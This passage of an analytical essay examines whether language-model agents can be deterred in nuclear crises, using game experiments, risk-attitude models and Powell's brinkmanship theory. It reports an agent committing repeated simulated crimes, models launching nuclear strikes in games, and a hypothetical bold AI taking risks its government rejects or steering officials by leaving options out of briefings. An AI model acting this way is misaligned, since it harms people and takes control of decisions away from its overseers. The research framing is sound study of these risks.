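Cobben and colleagues suggest that the catastrophic outcome of a crash in Chicken deterred models that readily defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is plausible, especially for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but the two games differ in more than how bad the worst outcome is. A selfish player should always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but should swerve in Chicken if the other player seems likely to go straight. The Chicken scores also include some games in which only one player swerved, because the combined payoff was sometimes as high as when both did.

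Cobben and colleagues ran a better test by adding messages or contracts to the stories for six models, which changed what the models expected the other side to do. When this text indicated that the other side would swerve, a model often went straight. Both sides received the same reassurance, so crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. The added text also changed other parts of the stories, but the result is what the deterrence condition predicts. The models had held back partly to avoid a crash, and many no longer did so when the danger seemed to disappear.

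This is stronger evidence of deterrence than anything in Payne's games. It also shows how a government could weaken its own threat. If it tries to calm a crisis by signalling that it will probably give way, it may encourage a model on the other side to press on. A promise to spare a target that complies doesn't have this effect, because defiance is still dangerous.

### Penalties for AI agents

Researchers can also test how models respond to penalties for breaking rules, and they can repeat these tests far more often than a nuclear crisis. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin built a simulated town of ten agents, all running on Grok 4.20. The agents could work, talk, vote and commit crimes such as theft and intimidation. Crime earned them Influence, which raised their pay. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report brought an immediate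 penalty.

The researchers compared two systems of proof. In one, a report succeeded about as often as police in New South Wales, Australia, solve that kind of crime. For intimidation, that was 49% of the time. In the other, every action left a signed record, so a true report always succeeded. The prompt told the agents which system applied.

One agent, Anchor, seemed impossible to deter. In the main test, it committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that penalties did not change the behaviour of the agents that received them.

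But by their own rough calculation, the penalties were too low to deter. Intimidation earned an agent 80 points of Influence. A proven report took away 210, but other agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was at most about 70.

| | Uncertain proof | Certain proof |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from one intimidation | 80 | 80 |
| Expected penalty | 34 | 69 |
| Share of crimes that others would have to report to deter | 78% | 38% |

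Crime therefore gained points on average under both systems, so an agent maximising expected value would have continued. But under certain proof, intimidation gained only about 11 points on average, so even slight risk aversion would have deterred it. A constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) coefficient of 0.0022 per point is enough, which means valuing a 50% chance of 100 points at about 47 points. If Anchor knew these rates and was weighing gains against losses, it was either very close to risk-neutral or risk-seeking.

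Anchor probably wasn't weighing the penalties. Its profile told it to create conflict, including through physical confrontations, and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict rather than as a penalty. Switching off the effects of Influence also didn't clearly change the amount of crime. A punishment won't deter a target that welcomes it, however likely the punishment is. Writing that kind of goal into a model's instructions can therefore make the model impossible to deter without changing its attitude to risk.

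The other nine agents may have responded to the penalties. The first test ran for three days of game time, and agents could report crimes only at a police station. The second ran for two days, and agents could report crimes from anywhere.

| Crimes by agents other than Anchor | No enforcement | Uncertain proof | Certain proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 39 | 18 | 9 |
| Second test | not tested | 28 | 11 |

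Crime fell as proof became more certain, as the deterrence condition predicts. But the numbers are small, and results varied a lot across the only five runs in each condition. The agents may also have responded more to the wording of their prompt than to the penalties. In the first test, others reported only 4% of crimes under certain proof, so the expected penalty for intimidation was about 9 points, compared with a gain of 80. The agents still committed the fewest crimes in that condition, perhaps because the prompt told them that "a reported crime is always proven". If so, the threat worked because the agents believed it, even though it was rarely carried out.

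Penalties also led to retaliation. In the second test, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

In a later experiment, researchers divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the town. When that organisation cheated, it filed 55 false reports, and each one led to a penalty for an innocent agent. Agents from the other two organisations attempted five crimes against its members, compared with six when it was honest. In theory, the false penalties should have weakened deterrence, because agents could no longer avoid punishment by behaving well. However, the test is weak because the town blocked the agents' crimes, and they had been told in the prompt that it would.

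### Punishment in a public goods game

In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used a version with four players, ten rounds and 20 tokens per player in each round. Each token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing benefited the group but lost the contributor 0.6 tokens. In some games, players could pay to punish others after seeing the others' contributions. Among people, the option to punish raises contributions.

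Teo tested versions of Qwen2.5 with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Teo calls the punishment stage "inert" and reports that some models punished players who had contributed.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the models were indifferent to punishment, because they hardly adjusted to anything that happened during a game. People's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round without punishment, while the models' usually stayed flat or rose. Even the largest model almost never cut its contribution in the last round, when cooperation could no longer bring future benefits. But when Teo told that model directly how much the others were contributing, it adjusted its own contribution about as much as people do. It may have been able to respond to a stated fact but not to learn from experience. If so, stating the penalty and its probability might affect such a model more than punishing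 it repeatedly.

Other experiments suggest that penalties can work. Cobben and colleagues tested five ways of improving outcomes in their stories, including contracts with penalties for breaking them, and all five helped. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite a donation game in which costly punishment helped a population of agents running on one model keep cooperating. Teo's models are small and old, so they are poor evidence about how GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 would respond.

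### Changing probability and severity separately

The most direct test of the deterrence condition would vary the probability and severity of a penalty independently. Hyland-Wood and colleagues varied only the probability. They also describe the *Law in Silico* experiment, in which agents committed fewer simulated crimes when they believed the punishment was more severe. The two experiments used different tasks, so their results don't show whether probability or severity has more effect.

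Comparing a model's responses to larger penalties and to more probable ones would reveal its attitude to risk. For an expected-value maximiser, doubling a penalty's size raises the expected loss as much as doubling its probability. Doubling the size has more effect than doubling the probability under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), and less under diminishing sensitivity. Research on human crime generally finds that people respond more to a greater chance of getting caught than to a harsher sentence, which fits diminishing sensitivity but could have other causes.

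Two offers are enough to tell some types of target apart. Both offer a gain of 10, but the first has a 40% chance of losing 10 instead, and the second has a 0.5% chance of losing 1,000 instead. The human values in the last row are again Tversky and Kahneman's for loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity, with undistorted odds.

| Target | 40% chance of losing 10 | 0.5% chance of losing 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
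| Expected-value maximiser | goes ahead | goes ahead |
| CARA, a = 0.02 | goes ahead | holds back |
| Human values | holds back | goes ahead |

Researchers could put the same two choices into a crisis game, state the odds clearly, and guarantee that a side that complies will be safe. They should count a model that stays where it is as deterred, and include rounds without any threat to show how often it would have held back anyway. They should also ask the model how likely it thinks the punishment is, because if it goes ahead while believing the stated odds, disbelief can't be the reason.

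## Which threats would work on which kind of model

A government that wants to prevent a challenge can choose what kind of threat to make as well as how large to make it. In the running example, restraint is worth 0 to the target and a successful challenge is worth 10. Suppose the threatener has four options:

- limited punishment that is almost certain: a 90% chance of losing 10 instead of winning 10
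- a small chance of catastrophe: a 5% chance of losing 100
- a vague threat: a chance of losing 100 that lies somewhere between 1% and 10%
- denial of the gain: defences that leave the challenge a 5% chance of success, with a cost of 5 if it fails

The table shows how four kinds of target would respond. The risk-averse target has CARA utility with a = 0.02. The target with human values has Tversky and Kahneman's loss aversion, diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting. The erratic target weighs losses differently each time, so its threshold for the catastrophe is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 40%.

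| Target | Limited punishment | Small chance of catastrophe | Vague threat | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value maximiser | holds back | goes ahead | goes ahead, unless it assumes a risk above 9.1% | holds back |
| Risk-averse | holds back | holds back | holds back, unless it assumes a risk below 2.8% | holds back |
| Human values | holds back | holds back | holds back, unless it assumes a risk below 1.5% | holds back |
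| Erratic | holds back | holds back one time in eight | hard to predict | holds back |

Limited punishment and denial stop all four targets, because the bad outcome is so likely that the exact weight a target gives it hardly matters. A threat of limited punishment is also easier to believe than a threat of certain catastrophe, since carrying it out harms the threatener less.

The targets differ more when the bad outcome is less certain. The next table shows how likely a bad outcome must be before each target holds back.

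| Bad outcome | Expected-value maximiser | Risk-averse | Human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 5 | 67% | 63% | 40% |
| Lose 10 | 50% | 45% | 21% |
| Lose 100 | 9.1% | 2.8% | 1.5% |

Caution lowers the chance required to deter the risk-averse target by a tenth when it stands to lose 10, but by more than two-thirds when it stands to lose 100. Loss aversion like that of humans matters for losses of every size, but most newer models showed little of it in coin tosses. A threatener who relies on sanctions or strong defences against such a model can therefore largely ignore its attitude to risk, which matters less than how much the model values the prize.

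Denial can also work against a target that is already losing. Suppose restraint means a certain loss of 50. Limited punishment fails because losing 10 is much better than losing 50, and it would take a 55% risk of catastrophe to stop an expected-value maximiser. But if a failed challenge leaves the target at −55, a challenge with a 5% chance of success is worth −51.75, so the expected-value maximiser and the risk-averse target both hold back. The target with human values goes ahead because it treats a 95% chance of failure as only 85%. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) likewise suggest, based on research about air power, that nuclear threats of denial may succeed more often than threats of punishment.

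The effect of a vague threat depends on how much risk the target assumes. The expected-value maximiser and both cautious targets all hold back if they assume a 10% risk and go ahead if they assume 1%. Attitude to risk matters only between these figures. An ambiguity-averse model might assume the worst. A threatener who can make a 10% risk believable still does better by stating it, because an expected-value maximiser that takes the midpoint of a vague range will go ahead.

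### Brinkmanship as a competition in risk-taking

When two nuclear powers threaten each other with a small chance of catastrophe, each side both makes a threat and faces one. Schelling treated such a crisis as a competition in risk-taking, and Powell (2003) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*. In the model, the risk of nuclear war rises as the crisis goes on, and each side decides how long to hold out.

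Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of disaster it would run in order to win:

resolve = (w + s) / (w + d),

where w is the value of winning, s the cost of giving in and d the cost of disaster. With w = 10, s = 0 and d = 100, resolve is 9.1%, the same as the deterrence threshold of an expected-value maximiser. If giving in cost 20, resolve would be 27%.

Powell compares the crisis to an auction in which the two sides bid risk instead of money. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run the risk that the lower bidder is willing to accept, because the crisis lasts until that side gives up. A side that knows it will lose has no reason to bid. If one side would give up at a 2.8% risk and the other at 9.1%, and both know this, the first yields immediately and neither runs any risk.

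Suppose the first side then puts an expected-value maximiser in charge. Both sides now have a limit of 9.1%, so neither can count on the other to give up first. If both press on to their limits, the risk of disaster reaches 9.1%.

But that figure is a maximum, because resolve is the risk a state would run to guarantee victory. When the other side's resolve is uncertain, holding out a little longer only makes victory a little more likely. In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less, and a state whose own resolve is 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%. This is still more dangerous than the original situation, in which the cautious side yielded at once.

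Schram and Kenkel point out in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War* that states in real crises compete over who will accept more risk but also use limited force, which affects the political outcome as well as the risk of escalation. An agent that accepts more risk than its opponent might therefore still lose if it has weaker conventional forces.

### The incentive to field a bolder agent

Delegating to an agent gives the cautious state a chance to win a contest it would otherwise certainly lose. An agent with a limit of 15% would do even better, and a rival that knew about it would yield at once. Developers can train a model to take more or less risk, so a state could choose an agent for this purpose.

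Powell's analysis of missile defence shows the harm such a choice might do. Defences reduce the damage a state expects from a nuclear attack, which raises its resolve and makes a weaker nuclear power more likely to back down. But if the weaker power was clearly the more determined side to begin with, better defences also make it less clear who will back down first. The risk of nuclear war then rises as defences improve, until they are almost perfect. This happens even if nobody overestimates the defences, because the protected state deliberately presses harder.

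A bolder agent affects a state's resolve much as a missile defence would. Raising the cautious state's limit from 2.8% to 9.1% has the same effect on its resolve as a defence that removes 72% of the harm, as the state values it. But the agent doesn't stop any missiles, so a war would be just as destructive as before.

Whether delegation is worth it for the cautious state depends on how often the rival yields and how far the crisis goes if it doesn't. Suppose that when the rival refuses to yield, the risk of disaster climbs to 9.1%, and each side is equally likely to win if there is no disaster. By the cautious state's own values, delegation is then better than giving in only if the rival has more than a 73% chance of yielding at once. If the risk reaches only Powell's 1.5%, a chance of about 3% is enough. Delegation is therefore most tempting to a state that expects the crisis to end early.

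The rival can respond by choosing a bolder agent of its own. If both states do this, neither gains an advantage, but both may run a larger risk. A bolder agent also doesn't guarantee winning. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that when each side is unsure of the other's resolve, the more resolute state may not prevail, and greater resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail.

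*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. Such a state would lose a lot by giving in, so s is large and its resolve is already high. It may care less about finding a bolder agent than about convincing others that it will carry out its threats.

### Automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz study a more extreme kind of delegation, in which a computer can launch nuclear weapons without further human approval. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system came close to this. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and lost contact with the leadership, it gave an officer in a bunker the authority to launch. A fully automated system could make a threat more believable, because it would carry out the threat even if that was suicidal.

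An agent that maximises expected value wouldn't make a threat believable in this way. When the time came to retaliate, it would weigh the consequences again and be as unwilling as a cautious leader to start a war that destroys its own side. It can help a state run a small risk for longer, but it can't replace a Dead Hand.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes threats more effective by describing a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 to 800 members of the British public. In the scenario, Russia threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked its forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, and others read that a computer would launch the weapon automatically. On average, those who read about the automated system put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat 12 percentage points higher.

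But between 42% and 47% of participants in each group still supported military action. In the running example, a rise in risk from 5% to 17% would stop an expected-value maximiser. The participants had reason to accept more risk than that, because restraint would mean abandoning Estonia and breaking a treaty commitment.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report that they repeated the experiment with 117 members of parliament, who read both versions. Support for backing down was nine points higher when the threat was automated, although on average the politicians didn't find automated threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less confident in their estimates of the risk when the threat was automated. That would fit ambiguity aversion, but they didn't measure confidence.

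Fear of an accident is another possible reason to back down from an automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that risk aversion could make this fear stronger. But an automated system might launch by mistake even after the target has complied, and any such risk raises the target's threshold for backing down. The danger of accidents therefore helps a threatener only if they can credibly promise to switch the system off once the target backs down.

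### Why a state might refuse

Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders would probably reject automated launch because it could malfunction or be hacked and because leaders dislike giving up control. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, but an automated system might have retaliated.

Delegation below the nuclear level can be dangerous too. In RAND's wargame about a conventional conflict, players used different levels of autonomy to signal their resolve, but the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. A bold agent that didn't notice its rival giving in could keep raising the risk after it had won.

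Delegation can also weaken the promise that a target will be safe if it complies. Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that a state may struggle to reassure its opponent if it can't easily take back decisions it has delegated to an AI. Even uncertainty about whether it can may cause this problem.

Delegation also brings no bargaining advantage unless the rival knows about it. A state could announce that it uses a bold agent, but a cautious state has the same reason to say so. The state with the bold agent is unlikely to prove its claim by sharing the code, because an enemy might find weaknesses in it. It could therefore take on the extra risk without making its rival any more likely to yield.

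Finally, a bold agent may take risks that its own government considers unacceptable. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, the expected-value maximiser continues, while the cautious government would rather give in. A rival may expect the government to stop the agent if it still has the power to do so. But if the government gives up that power, it may have to accept a gamble it would never have chosen.

### Who makes the decision

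Applying laboratory results to real threats requires four assumptions:

- The model's choice determines what the state does.
- Its attitude to hypothetical money carries over to war.
- The deterrer knows that attitude.
- The attitude stays fixed.

If the model only advises an official, the state's decision also depends on how the official uses the advice. Suppose the official would hold back at a 2.8% risk and the model at 9.1%. If the state goes ahead only when both agree, it holds back at 2.8%. If the official always follows the model, the state holds back at 9.1%. A human veto therefore removes most of the bargaining advantage of a bold model, as long as the official is willing to use the veto.

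Officials may rely on the model too much to use the veto. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, reports evidence of such automation bias from an experiment in which participants faced a situation like Petrov's. A model could also influence officials without making a recommendation, for instance by leaving some options out of a briefing.

All five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have committed to human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. India and Pakistan have made similar statements, but the association lists none from Israel or North Korea. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in January 2026 that Russia hadn't made such a pledge, but Russia said in its report to that year's treaty conference that human judgment plays a "decisive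 role". The American commitment is broader than most, covering both informing the president's decisions and carrying them out.

These commitments make it less likely that a model will launch nuclear weapons, but they don't keep models out of brinkmanship. The nuclear powers haven't agreed on definitions or rules for how AI may assist in nuclear operations, or on how to enforce human control. Steps well short of a nuclear launch, such as sending ships into disputed waters, also add to the risk in a crisis. A state could let a model recommend or even control such steps while leaving every decision to use nuclear weapons to humans.

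### From hypothetical money to war

A model's choices about hypothetical money probably don't reveal how it would act in a war. Lottery choices didn't predict the models' advice on personal dilemmas, and Fish and colleagues found that lottery choices didn't predict which advice people preferred either. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that lottery choices may not predict what models do when they act as agents. They also point out that someone may refuse a gamble on a large sum either from caution or because they have little use for more money. A model that refuses such a gamble might still place a very high value on keeping a province.

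Crisis games look more like war, but they also have problems. For instance, we can't infer a threshold from the 25% rate of de-escalation in Payne's games, because the games had no catastrophe much worse than losing. A model's response can also depend on how the question is posed. Touchent reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 often launched a nuclear strike when the same kind of decision was part of a game.

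Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In Napoleonic wargames run by League and Dawson, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. They add that running the same model a thousand times won't reveal its biases, because every run shares them. Researchers need something outside the model to compare it with, but no two countries have ever fought each other with nuclear weapons, so there is no real nuclear war between countries to use for that comparison.

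Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games played by models are evidence about the models and not about human decisions in a nuclear crisis. This is a good reason not to use such games to predict what a president would do. It is a weaker objection to using them to predict how a model would respond to a threat, although the games would still have to resemble the situations in which governments use models.

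Panda and Reddie also suggest why models might misjudge threats. Governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. Their private doubts rarely enter the training data. A model might therefore take threats more seriously than an experienced official would, which would make it easier to deter even if its attitude to risk were the same. But a model that has learned to exaggerate its own side's resolve might take longer to back down. Researchers could test these hypotheses by asking models to estimate how likely various threats are to be real.

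### What the deterrer knows

Deterrence works best when each side knows the other's limits. In Powell's model, a crisis occurs only if there is real doubt about which side is more resolute. If everyone knew that one government followed a language model with a 2.8% threshold and its rival followed one with a 9.1% threshold, there would be no crisis.

A government with a cautious model has good reason to hide that caution. Its rival may not know which model it uses, what instructions the model receives or how much officials trust it. League and Dawson argue that learning this could bring a strategic advantage. The rival would also need to know how much the government values winning and how bad it considers a disaster.

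If leading models continue to move towards maximising expected value, deterrers may be able to ignore differences in attitude to risk. Resolve would then depend only on the stakes. This could make crises rarer when one side clearly has more to lose by giving in. But if the stakes are similar, the two governments' models would have similar resolve, and in Powell's model such close contests are the most dangerous.

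### Whether the attitude stays fixed

Some models have very stable attitudes to simple gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues changed the wording, option order and format of their token gamble, and none of these changes moved the certainty equivalent of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6 by more than 0.2 tokens. A threatener who had measured one of these models on one version of the gamble could predict its choices on the others.

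Claude Opus 5 was much less stable, although the paper's text calls it the most stable of the four. Its certainty equivalent differed by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. If one token is one unit of the running example and CARA holds, a drop that large from 9.5 tokens would lower its threshold from 5.2% to 0.6%. A threatener might then think it needed a 6% risk when 1% would be enough.

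A model that is stable in a token game also won't necessarily be stable in a crisis. When Touchent asked for the same decision in different languages, some models became much more or less likely to launch a nuclear strike. League and Dawson recommend using a fixed version of a model throughout a study, because an update could change its behaviour. A foreign government can't expect its rival to keep using the same version just to make the model easier to predict.

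### Rational deterrence theory and its critics

Even a perfect measure of a model's attitude to risk might not be enough to predict whether a threat will work. Lebow and Stein (1989) argued in *Rational Deterrence Theory* that theories of deterrence based on rational choice usually assume a challenger that is rational, willing to take risks for gain, free of domestic constraints, and able to tell whether it is the challenger or the defender. They read the evidence as showing that such challengers are uncommon, and that leaders sometimes calculate as the theories predict but still act differently.

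Powell's partial reply is that rational deterrence theory doesn't imply that threats always work, because two rational states can end up in disaster when each thinks the other will back down. A failure of deterrence is therefore not evidence that leaders were irrational. But this doesn't answer the objection that leaders may act against their own calculations, or that domestic politics may matter more to them than the threat. Pauly and McDermott argue that a nuclear threat is frightening partly because an angry or humiliated leader might carry it out even though doing so makes no sense.

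Language models fit some of the assumptions that Lebow and Stein criticised better than people do. A reasoning model can calculate expected value and choose accordingly, and it does not have to win elections. But not all models are willing to take risks for gain, since some turn down favourable gambles.

Domestic politics also matters when a model advises a government, because the official who reads its advice may reject it for fear of looking weak. The model usually learns from a briefing whether its side is the challenger or the defender. If both governments describe the disputed territory as their own, both models may conclude that they are defending it. Each would then count giving in as a loss, which by Powell's formula raises the resolve of both sides.
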